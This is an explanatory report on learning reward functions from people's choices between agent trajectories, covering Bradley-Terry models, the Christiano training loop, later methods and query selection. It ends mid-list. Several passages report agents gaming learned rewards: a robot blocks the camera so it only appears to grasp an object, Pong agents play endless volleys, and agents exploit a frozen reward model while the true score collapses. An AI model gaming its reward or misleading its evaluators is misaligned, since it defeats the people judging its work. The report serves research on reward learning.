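# Learning what people want by asking them to choose between an agent's trajectories

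## What it means to choose between two trajectories

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, using people's choices between pieces of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each of the agent's steps, and the agent learns by trial and error to get the highest total score it can. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that rule, but people can often still pick the better of two attempts, and a program can fit a reward function to their choices. Statisticians have studied pairwise choices since the 1920s, mostly between things like foods or chess players. Around 2011, machine learning researchers began using such choices to train agents.

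### A robot, a desk and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full mug of coffee from one end of a desk to the other, with an open laptop in between. The arm can go straight across in four seconds, but for one of those seconds the mug is a few centimetres from the keyboard. It can also swing wide around the laptop, which takes nine seconds. Someone who works at the desk looks at both routes and picks one.

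Real robots face much the same problem. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) taught a robot to move groceries through a checkout. They also give the example of a household robot that should carry a glass of water upright and well away from electronic devices. Their software tagged objects with properties such as "liquid", "fragile" and "electronic", and learned how each pair of properties should affect the robot's path.

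A trajectory is the sequence of situations the robot passes through, together with the action it takes in each. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as the one second in which the mug passes the keyboard. A plan is a trajectory the robot has proposed but not yet carried out. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in any situation, so it covers more situations than any single trajectory contains. If somebody moves the laptop, the same policy produces a different trajectory. People judge trajectories, and training uses their judgments to change the policy. A query is one question to the person, usually "which of these two do you prefer?"

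A reward function for this robot might subtract 0.2 points for every second of travel and a further 2 points for every second near the laptop. The direct route then totals −2.8 (four seconds of travel, one of them near the laptop) and the wide route −1.8. The reward function is a hypothesis about the person at the desk, who doesn't have these numbers in mind. The learning program tries to find numbers that would account for the person's choices.

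### Choosing, showing, scoring, correcting

The most direct way to convey a task is to demonstrate it, say by guiding the robot's arm across the desk, and have the agent learn from the recording. This takes skill with the robot's body, which is not much like a human one. Jain and colleagues point out that the person has to supply the configuration of the whole arm at every moment, consistent in space and time, and not just the path of the hand. Sometimes a demonstration is impossible. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had in mind swarms of small robots, whose target behaviour an expert can hardly act out, though the expert can still tell a better attempt from a worse one. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, liken the person to a sports coach, who cannot perform at the athlete's level but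 can still give useful feedback.

A person who scores a trajectory doesn't have to perform the task, but they do need a consistent scale. To give the direct route six out of ten, they must remember what a six meant forty routes ago. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and made them more consistently, partly because a scale held in working memory shifts over time. Experts have trouble with numbers too. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) mentions a study of cancer treatment whose designers set the reward for a patient's death at −60, and it is hard to justify that number over −600. The same paper adds that everyone agrees a corner in football is worth more than a throw-in and less than a goal, but can't put figures on the differences.

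With a correction, the person changes what the robot proposes. Jain and colleagues offered two ways to do this. The person can click on the first path in a ranked list that is better than the robot's top-ranked one, or move the arm by hand to improve one point of the path. The corrected path need not be the best one, because their learning guarantee requires only that corrections tend to be improvements. A correction is therefore close to a comparison in which the person has supplied one of the two options. If both routes on offer pass over the keyboard, choosing between them never shows the robot a good route, but a correction can. Jain and colleagues recommend moving the arm by hand when the top paths are all bad but in the right order. The drawback is that a person has to touch the robot. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) list this as a safety problem in *APReL*, a description of a software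 library for learning from preferences.

Comparison is easiest when the person can recognise good behaviour but cannot produce it, and when the two options differ visibly. Judgements between similar trajectories are difficult and prone to error, so Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, looked for pairs that differed a good deal. But a choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues note, whereas a demonstration contains an action for every moment of the task.

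It also matters whether the robot has already carried out the trajectories being compared. A person who compares plans can veto a risky one before any coffee spills. The checkout robot worked this way. It showed its candidate paths in a simulator, and the user either let it carry out the top one or improved on it. But the person is then judging a forecast, and a drawn path does not show whether the coffee will slosh. A person who compares executed trajectories sees what the robot did, including any spills. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), which the same three researchers published before *APRIL*, deliberately used executed trajectories. The robot carried out each candidate policy, and the expert ranked it against others. Akrour and colleagues argued that simulating swarms takes a lot of computation and is inaccurate, whereas a trajectory that a robot has run is certain to be feasible.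 But executing trajectories means that the failures happen too, and a careless route that happened to end well can look like a good one.

### From a choice to a probability

People are not perfectly consistent. Someone who generally favours the wide route will now and then pick the direct one, and a program that treated every choice as infallible would soon run into contradictions. It needs a preference model, an assumption about how likely the person is to choose each option given the person's reward function. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry rule. Write R(A) for the total reward of trajectory A and R(B) for that of trajectory B. Then

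P(the person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

With the rewards above, the wide route scores −1.8 and the direct route −2.8. The difference is 1, so the person picks the wide route with probability 0.73. If the mug on the direct route spends two of its four seconds beside the keyboard, that route's score drops to −4.8, the difference grows to 3, and the probability rises to 0.95. When two routes have equal scores, the person picks each with probability 0.5.

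The rule is easier to understand in terms of odds. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and odds multiply along a chain. The wide route beats the direct one at 2.7 to 1, and the direct one beats the dawdling one at 7.4 to 1. The wide route must therefore beat the dawdling one at 2.7 times 7.4, or about 20 to 1, which is the same 0.95 probability as before. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) sets out a 1955 proof that the rule follows from this multiplication of odds alone. The rule restricts people's preferences by requiring everything they care about in a trajectory, including the speed and the laptop, to add up to a single number.

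The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so choices cannot determine where zero lies. They also cannot determine the size of the unit. Bewley and colleagues divide the difference by a constant that represents how erratic the person is. A difference of 3 with the constant set to 3 gives a probability of 0.73, the same as a difference of 1 with the constant set to 1. Choices therefore cannot distinguish someone who cares a great deal about laptops but answers carelessly from someone who cares mildly and answers carefully.

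The rule is much older than its use with robots. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) retells an example from their paper, in which two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three different diets. Each diet appeared in ten of each taster's comparisons. One taster preferred the first diet once and each of the other two seven times. The other preferred the first diet seven times, the second five times and the third three times. Added together, the counts are 8, 12 and 10 out of 20, which makes the tasters look nearly indifferent when they actually disagreed. A fitted score depends on who made the choices, and a score fitted to several people's combined choices may not describe any of them.

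Bradley found that the rule usually fitted his food and consumer testing data well. Where it failed, he often found that one or more products had a characteristic the others lacked, which could sway the tasters whenever such a product was in the pair. For a robot, the equivalent might be a route that passes over somebody's hand. The choice of curve matters much less. An older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone uses the normal distribution instead of the exponential formula, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar results.

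### "Equally good" and "cannot compare"

The basic rule does not allow ties. Bradley and Terry's tasters had to pick one sample, and many later systems force a choice in the same way. Statisticians later extended the rule to allow ties. Bradley describes one extension from 1967 that uses a threshold to make a tie more likely when the two scores are close. If the threshold is 0.5 and the wide route is ahead by 1, the person picks the wide route with probability 0.62, picks the direct route with probability 0.18, and calls them equal with probability 0.20. An answer of "equally good" is therefore evidence that the two totals are close. The APReL library accepts "About Equal" as an answer, and Bıyık and colleagues report that learning can become more efficient when people are allowed to give it.

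Fürnkranz and colleagues define preferences using a single relation, "at least as good as". If it holds in one direction only, the person strictly prefers one trajectory. If it holds in both directions, the trajectories are equally good. "Cannot compare" means that it holds in neither direction, which can happen when the agent pursues several goals and each trajectory does better on a different one. In the coffee query, for example, a person who needs the coffee in five seconds and also cannot afford a new laptop may be unable to compare the trajectories.

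No reward function can represent a person's inability to compare two routes, because it assigns each route a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Recording "cannot compare" as a tie treats the routes as close in value, which the person never said. Forcing a choice is no better, since it records a preference that may not exist. Within the Bradley-Terry rule, the safest option is to leave the query out of the fit, although the fitted function will still rank the two routes.

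### The first experiments with agents

The researchers who brought these ideas to agents in 2011 and 2012 disagreed about what people should compare. Akrour and colleagues chose whole runs. In their 2011 experiments, a simulated robot had to get through a maze, and the better run was the one that got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. Two runs tied if they differed by less than 50 units of distance or 50 time steps. The robot reached the goal after showing the expert 39 runs on average, compared with 140 when no learned model weeded out unpromising candidates first.

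*APRIL*, a year later, simplified the query to whether a new run was better than the best one so far. To see how much the more limited feedback slowed learning, Akrour and colleagues compared their program with one that started from an expert's demonstration. On a simulated cancer treatment, where the better run was the one that ended with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity, the program with the demonstration found the best dosing policy in its second round. The program that learned from comparisons caught up after about 15 rounds. On a task of driving a car up a mountain, the program with the demonstration took 7 rounds and the other again took about 15. Fifteen rounds is not many, but both tasks were small, since two numbers were enough to describe the patient or the car at any moment.

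Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli thought that comparing whole runs was too demanding for a person. Their queries showed two short simulated runs from the same starting point, mostly ten steps long, or a few seconds of riding for a bicycle task. They also asked a different question, which was which run looked more like the behaviour the expert had in mind, not which run earned more reward. They modelled the expert's errors with a normal curve, as Thurstone had.

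Fürnkranz and colleagues began with preferences between trajectories but used them to rank single actions. Their program tried each action available in a given situation, followed the current policy from there, and ranked the actions by how the resulting trajectories turned out. They pointed to annotated chess games, in which commentators mark good moves, dubious moves and blunders, as an existing source of human judgements of single actions.

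In each of these experiments, a formula written by the researchers answered the queries instead of a person. The formulas measured distance to the exit, tumour size plus toxicity, or closeness to a hand-designed policy. This was a reasonable way to test whether the learning worked, and it made the results easy to reproduce. It also meant that the researchers knew the reason behind every choice, whereas nobody knows why the person at the desk prefers one trajectory. That person may choose the wide route because it spares the laptop or because the arm moves more gently on it, and the program receives the same single bit in either case. The rest of this report therefore covers both how choices train an agent and how much they reveal about why people made them.

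## From choices to a trained agent

The experiments of 2011 and 2012 used small tasks and relied on formulas to answer the queries. Many of the early methods could not have handled harder tasks. They needed a finite list of situations and actions, or advance knowledge of how the environment would respond, as *SP3O* (2026), a paper on learning from segments, points out. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) removed these requirements by using neural networks, and they hired contractors to answer most of the queries. Most later methods keep this design and change one part of it.

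### The training loop

The program contains two neural networks. One is the policy. The other is the reward model, which takes in what the agent observes and does at a single step and outputs a number. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a game or a simulator. The reward model scores every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score.
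2. The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recent trajectories and shows a person two of them. The person picks the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The program refits the reward model to the answers so far, and the policy goes on training with the new version.

The coffee robot's untrained arm swings at random, so the first clips differ mostly in whether the mug stays upright, and the reward model learns to score upright mugs higher. Once the policy keeps the mug level, nearly every clip shows a level mug, and the pairs differ in other ways, such as how close the arm passes to the laptop. The early answers contain almost no information about laptops, so the queries have to continue while the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues asked a quarter of the robot queries at the start, using clips from an untrained policy, and spread the rest over the training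 run at a falling rate.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had started both runs in a pair from the same situation. Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the environment to do this, so one clip might open with the agent in trouble and the other with it doing well. They told the contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and to pick the clip in which "better things happen". They also removed clues to the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens, and they kept the simulations running after a robot fell over, because an early ending would have given the agent information about the task.

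### Fitting the reward model

To fit the reward model, the program totals its scores over each clip and applies the Bradley-Terry rule. It then measures how badly the resulting probability matches the person's answer, using the cross-entropy loss. For clips A and B,

loss = −[μ(A) ln P(A) + μ(B) ln P(B)]

Here P(A) is the reward model's probability that the person picks A, and μ records the person's answer. If the person picked A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. If the person answered "can't tell", the program discards the pair.

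Suppose the reward model scores the wide route 1 point higher than the direct one, which means it predicts that the person will pick the wide route with probability 0.73. If the person picks the wide route, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person picks the direct route, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of these losses over all the choices. A surprising choice has more effect than an expected one, because the slope of the loss is 0.73 when the person picks the direct route and only 0.27 when they pick the wide one.

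People also press the wrong key now and then, even when the choice is obvious. The plain Bradley-Terry rule penalizes these mistakes too heavily. If the model puts one clip ahead by 10 points, it gives the other a probability of about 0.00005, so a single mistake adds 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues write this as a formula, replacing the predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. Every answer then has a probability of at least 0.05, and the same mistake adds only about 3 to the loss. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so the assumption amounts to a mistake rate of at least 5%. Ibarz and colleagues later observed rates of 5% to 10% in their own annotators.

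Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models. Each learned from its own random resample of the answers, in which some answers appear several times and others not at all. The program put the models' outputs on a common scale and used their average as the reward. To pick queries, it drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed the person those on which the three models differed most. This rule was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because it slowed training and did not improve on random choice.

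### Robots and Atari games

Contractors took three to five seconds over an average query, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Short clips kept this time manageable. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, who had asked about whole runs, in less than ten times the human time.

The robot experiments covered eight simulated tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward. With 700 labels (answered queries), the agents nearly matched agents trained on the task's true reward function. Human labels were usually a little less effective than labels computed from the true reward, and at worst half as efficient. With 1,400 computed labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from, because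 the reward model also assigns reward to behaviour that usually comes just before a reward.

On one task, with a robot called Ant, human labels did much better than labels computed from the true reward. The contractors had been told to prioritize standing upright over speed. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. Part of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the instructions, since the contractors were applying a stated priority rather than their own preferences. The human results come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers did the labelling on two of the eight tasks.

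Atari games were harder. The researchers used 5,500 human labels on each of seven games. On most of them, human labels worked about as well as the same number of computed labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer computed labels. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on computed labels improved a lot, but even they never matched agents trained on the game score.

In Q*bert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, though with computed labels it eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues think short clips of this game may be confusing to watch. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the game score. An agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so the score gives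 it almost nothing to learn from, whereas the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The learning algorithm was also part of the difficulty in Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues used a different one and scored about 1,600 from computed labels, where the 2017 agent had scored 0.

The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed, this time answering the queries themselves. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries in under an hour, during which it gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The team also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, but it produced a clumsier-looking backflip. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 queries. An Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300 queries, although changes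 in the background confused it.

A person can judge only what a clip shows. In another experiment OpenAI describes, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

Labour and computing cost similar amounts. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that further cuts to the number of labels would soon save little money.

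### Which parts mattered

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the agents on computed labels. On the robot tasks, clips worked much better than single frames, which would have required far more comparisons to get the same results. A longer clip gave the reward model more information per query but less per frame. It also took longer to watch, though with very short clips people spent most of their time working out what was going on. The researchers chose roughly the shortest length at which this was no longer the case.

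The researchers also tried fitting the model to the exact total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though an exact score contains more information than a choice. This was probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which made the totals hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither version was consistently better.

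When all the queries were asked at the start, some agents trained on Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and they played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that as the policy changes, the agent reaches situations that no query has covered. If the reward model overestimates the reward in those situations, the policy learns to seek them out. This is one cause of reward misidentification, in which a reward model predicts choices well but produces bad behaviour when an agent maximises it. If the queries continued during training, a person would soon see the volleys and prefer clips in which somebody scores.

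### Adding demonstrations

The 2017 method works badly when the agent never does anything worth comparing. If the agent can't get out of the first room of a game, every clip shows it failing, and people's choices between clips teach it very little. Comparisons also provide information slowly, at a rate Ibarz and colleagues put at a few hundred bits per hour of human time.

Their remedy was to begin with demonstrations. An expert played three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games, and the policy learned to imitate the expert before the queries started. In some experiments the program also made labels without asking anyone, by pairing a clip of the expert with a clip of the early agent and recording the expert's as better.

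With comparisons alone, the agent made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, two games in which points are rare. With demonstrations and the automatic labels, it averaged about 3,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with the expert's 33,000, and about 52,000 on Private Eye, compared with the expert's 72,000. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro because the expert played worse than the agents eventually did.

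Most of these labels were again computed from the game score. When contractors answered instead, the agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because the contractors made mistakes and partly because they had goals of their own. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

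Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model can do without further queries. They froze the model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent never did significantly better than one trained while the model was still changing, even though a fixed model should be easier to learn from. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, with the predicted reward climbing while the game score collapsed. A reward model that worked for the agent it was trained alongside can therefore still contain errors that another agent will exploit. When queries continued, such exploits appeared only temporarily.

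Other researchers kept the loop and tried to learn more from each label. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, describes PEBBLE, a method in which the agent practises without any reward before the queries begin. PEBBLE also rescores the agent's stored experience each time the reward model changes, so that it stays useful.

### Training the policy directly on the choices

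Learning a reward model and then running reinforcement learning on it is slow and often unstable. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) fit the policy directly to the choices. They assume that people judge a segment by how close its actions come to the best available ones, rather than by its summed reward, and that an ideal policy takes better actions exponentially more often. The logarithm of an action's probability under the ideal policy then measures how good the action is, so the method can use the policy's log-probabilities where the Bradley-Terry rule normally uses rewards.

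Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. Suppose two clips last two steps each. The policy gives the actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.20, and those in clip B probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.05. In the simplest version of the formula, the person picks A with probability 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 0.8. If the person picks A, training makes the actions in A more likely relative to those in B. The agent can learn from the recorded clips alone, without trial and error. The method also removes an ambiguity of reward models, which is that people's choices cannot fix the zero point of the rewards. The probabilities of all the actions in a situation must add up to 1, so they cannot all shift upwards.

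The remaining danger is that many policies fit a limited set of choices equally well, including some that favour actions that appear in none of the clips. Hejna and colleagues reduced this danger by giving the rejected clip less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions.

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. With one comparison for every two segments, it beat a method that learned a reward model first on five of the six tasks. When the policies had to work from images, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks, but theirs trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. The labels in these tests came from a program that judged segments exactly as the method assumes. Results were mixed on four walking and hopping datasets with 100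 or 500 real human choices. The method was clearly best on one dataset and well behind on another, where they suspect the single labeller followed a fixed set of rules.

### Whole segments or single steps

In Christiano's loop, the reward model learns from totals over whole clips, but the reinforcement learning algorithm uses the model's score for each step. The ablations did not examine this mismatch. The direct route across the desk totals −2.8. The model might reach this total with −0.2 for each ordinary second and −2.2 for the second beside the laptop, or with −0.7 for every second. Both explain the person's choice equally well. But if every second scores −0.7, the moment beside the laptop scores no worse than any other, and the policy gets no signal about which action to change.

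Comparing single frames would remove the mismatch, but people need more context than a frame provides. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) keeps the segments and changes how the policy is trained. The program learns a score from segment comparisons in the usual way, then trains the policy to imitate recorded segments, giving more weight to those with higher totals. In the simplest setting, a segment whose total is 1 point higher than another's counts about 2.7 times as much. Every action in a segment gets the same weight, so training never relies on the score of a single step alone.

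On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 computed preferences, PAWS succeeded 78% of the time on average, compared with 57% for plain imitation of the recorded segments and 74% for the best competing method. The most informative test kept the same kind of learned score but trained the policy on single-step scores, and success fell to between 63% and 67%. Most of the advantage therefore comes from applying the scores to segments of the same length as those used to learn them. Ten people who had not worked on the paper then labelled 50 pairs each for two of the tasks. PAWS did best on both, but its lead was clear only for opening a door and was within the margin of error for pressing a button.

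The same experiments were a harder test for contrastive preference learning. It reached 68% with 500 preferences, well above imitation, but 43% with 50, below the 46% that imitation reached without using the choices. Leaving out the reward model saves computation, but the method needs plenty of comparisons.

The setting favoured PAWS in one respect. Taranovic and colleagues built their data from four policies of different skill, so most segments were good or bad throughout. They acknowledge that equal weights suit such data and work less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions. The direct route across the desk is a mixed segment, with three harmless seconds and one dangerous second.

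### Checking a reward function before using it

All these methods leave the designer with the question of whether the reward function is any good. The usual way to find out is to train an agent on it and watch what happens, which is slow and expensive. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a cheaper check, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It measures how far a reward function and a person agree about which trajectory in each pair is better:

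coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function rates as equal, and Y is the number that only the person rates as equal. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Their example is a reward function for a car that gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten averages 4, so the reward function ranks this driver above the parked car, while most people would prefer the parked car. Each of the three scores looks sensible alone, and the fault appears only when someone compares these two options. The four options (the safe drive, the risky driver, the parked car and the crash) make six pairs. The reward function and most people agree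 on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

In a first study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of finished reward functions for a small grid world. They picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final reward functions hit the landing pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time otherwise. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because one group had six people and the other had five. Tuning was also laborious, taking more than 40 adjustments per person even with the coefficient.

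The same researchers therefore turned the coefficient into a loss for training reward models. Unlike plain cross-entropy, the new loss levels off when the model is badly wrong about a pair, so answers that the model cannot fit stop influencing its training. On three standard tasks with human labels, the new loss did as well as cross-entropy or somewhat better, with no statistically significant difference in the main results. It did better in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. Agents trained with it on 1,429 preferences for faster laps averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, compared with 277.7 for cross-entropy and 276.0 for the game team's default reward. Those preferences were generated from lap times rather than by people. The cross-entropy baseline, as the paper defines it, also lacks the 10% allowance for random answers, and that allowance would limit the influence of badly fitted answers in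 much the same way as the new loss.

Researchers can also use the coefficient to evaluate learned reward models when the true reward is known. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, found values for PEBBLE, a standard method, of 0.88 on a running task, 0.47 on a walking task and 0.35 on a humanoid standing task. So a standard method can produce a reward model whose ranking of trajectories only loosely matches the ranking under the true reward.

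A coefficient's reliability depends on the comparisons used to compute it. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), the coefficient reliably predicted which trained agents would win later comparisons only once the set of preferences was large enough. The full set held 400 preferences, while a single design run in that project collected at most 40. Variety also matters. In the grid world, 12 trajectories from agents with different habits gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200. But if all the trajectories come from one kind of situation, a reward function can score a perfect 1 and still be wrong about other situations.

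## Which pairs to show

The choice of comparisons matters during training too, because each answer takes a person several seconds and the program could already have predicted many of the answers. Ibarz and colleagues trained large neural networks and found that picking pairs by ensemble disagreement did not help. Roboticists have had more success with small reward functions, for which a program can calculate how much it is likely to learn from each answer.

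### What one answer rules out

Most of these methods assume that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of its features, which are measurable properties such as its duration. Suppose the coffee robot rates each route from 0 to 1 for speed and for clearance, meaning how far the mug stays from the laptop. Write s for the weight the person puts on speed and c for the weight they put on clearance. Then

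R = s × speed + c × clearance

The robot can measure the features but has to learn the weights. Assume that the person likes speed, so s is positive.

Route A has features (0.9, 0.2), which makes it fast but close to the laptop, and route B has features (0.4, 0.8). If the person picks B, 0.4s + 0.8c is greater than 0.9s + 0.2c, so c is more than 0.83 times s. The robot then shows route C, with features (0.9, 0.3), and route D, with features (0.5, 0.5). If the person picks C, 0.4s is greater than 0.2c, so c is less than 2 times s. Together, the two answers place the ratio of the weights, c/s, between 0.83 and 2.

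A random third pair could easily waste the person's time. If one route is both faster and farther from the laptop, anyone who values both features will pick it. Or the robot might compare (0.9, 0.2) with (0.8, 0.7), which tests whether the ratio is above 0.2, but the first answer already settled that. Random questions also become less useful as the range shrinks. Once it is a tenth of its original width, only about one random question in ten can narrow it further, if their cutoffs are spread evenly. If the robot instead always asks about the middle of the range, each answer halves it, so ten answers shrink it about a thousandfold.

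The program keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible set of weights, rather than ruling out weights after one answer, which could be wrong. After each answer, it uses the Bradley-Terry rule to raise the probability of the weights that predicted the answer and lower the probability of the others. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) represented the belief with 1,000 sampled sets of weights.

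### Scoring a question before asking it

The simplest selection rule, which Christiano and colleagues used, is to show the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that disagreement is a stand-in for the models' uncertainty and does not measure how useful a comparison would be. Adding models makes the stand-in more reliable but takes more computation.

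Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed a more exact rule in 2017, called volume removal. As Bıyık and Sadigh restate it, the program scores a pair of trajectories by

score = the smaller of E[1 − P(A)] and E[1 − P(B)]

P(A) is the probability that a person with a given set of weights picks A, and E is the average over the belief. The first term is the share of the belief that the answer "A" would remove, and the second is the share that "B" would remove. Taking the smaller one gives the share that is sure to be removed whichever answer the person gives.

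The flaw is that the score counts a person's indecision as progress. P(A) and P(B) add up to 1, so the score can never exceed 0.5, and two identical routes reach that maximum. The person picks each route with probability 0.5 whatever the weights, so either answer halves the probability of every set of weights. This counts as removing half the volume, but once the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, the belief is unchanged. Two routes that differ by a few millimetres score almost as high. The flaw depends on using the exact Bradley-Terry probabilities. To speed up sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace them with an approximation that gives both answers a probability of 1 when the routes are identical. With that approximation, identical routes would score 0.

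Information gain avoids the problem by measuring how much the belief itself is likely to change:

gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and w stands for the weights. The gain also equals the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own average uncertainty about it. The best question is therefore one whose answer the program can't predict but the person finds easy. Four cases show how the two rules differ:

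| Pair shown | Volume removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical routes | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Half the belief favours each route, and the person picks the better one 73% of the time | 0.5 | 0.16 bits |
| The belief splits 60 to 40, and the person always picks the better route | 0.4 | 0.97 bits |
| A route that everyone prefers against one that nobody does | 0 | 0 bits |

Volume removal ranks the third pair below the first two, although the first is useless and the third is about six times as informative as the second. When people answer without error, an even split is best under both volume removal and information gain. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) used information gain in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* because earlier experiments had shown failures of volume removal and consistently better results with information gain.

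### Learning the weights or learning the behaviour

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights as equally worth removing. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that this wastes some questions, because many different weights lead to the same behaviour.

With the four coffee routes, for example, the first two answers put the ratio of the weights between 0.83 and 2. Within that range, B is the best route if the ratio is above 1 and C is the best if it is below 1, so comparing B with C would settle which route the robot should take. But a program using information gain would compare A with D, two routes the robot will never take, because the cutoff for that pair, 1.33, is closer to the middle of the range. If every ratio in the range is equally likely and the person makes no mistakes, that answer would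 give 0.99 bits of information, compared with 0.59 for B and C.

Ellis and colleagues propose a rule that relies on a measure, chosen by the designer, of how well two reward functions agree. For each candidate question, the program updates its belief for each possible answer and calculates how well two reward functions drawn at random from the updated belief would agree on average. It then asks the question with the highest expected agreement. If agreement means having the same best route, the program shows B and C, but if it means ranking all four routes in the same order, the program shows A and D, because their order is more uncertain.

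The designer can also measure agreement on trajectories other than the ones the person sees. For example, a person might compare routes in a simulator while the program measures agreement on routes that the real robot will take. Ellis and colleagues tested the rule on an artificial problem, a simulated assistive robot and a language task with real data. They report improvements of up to 85% over information gain in learning reward functions that carry over to new settings. To use the rule, somebody has to know in advance what the reward function is for.

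### Asking in batches

All these rules make the person wait while the program updates its belief and searches for the next pair. Biyik and colleagues mention an earlier user study in which participants raised concerns about the speed. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that generating a question by information gain took an average of 0.4 seconds with four features and 6.3 seconds with 32, which is longer than Christiano's contractors took to answer a question.

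A program can save time by choosing ten questions at once. Several people can then answer in parallel. But the ten highest-scoring pairs are often near copies of one another, and the answer to the first makes the rest redundant. Bıyık and Sadigh compared four ways of filling a batch:

- Greedy selection takes the ten pairs with the highest scores.
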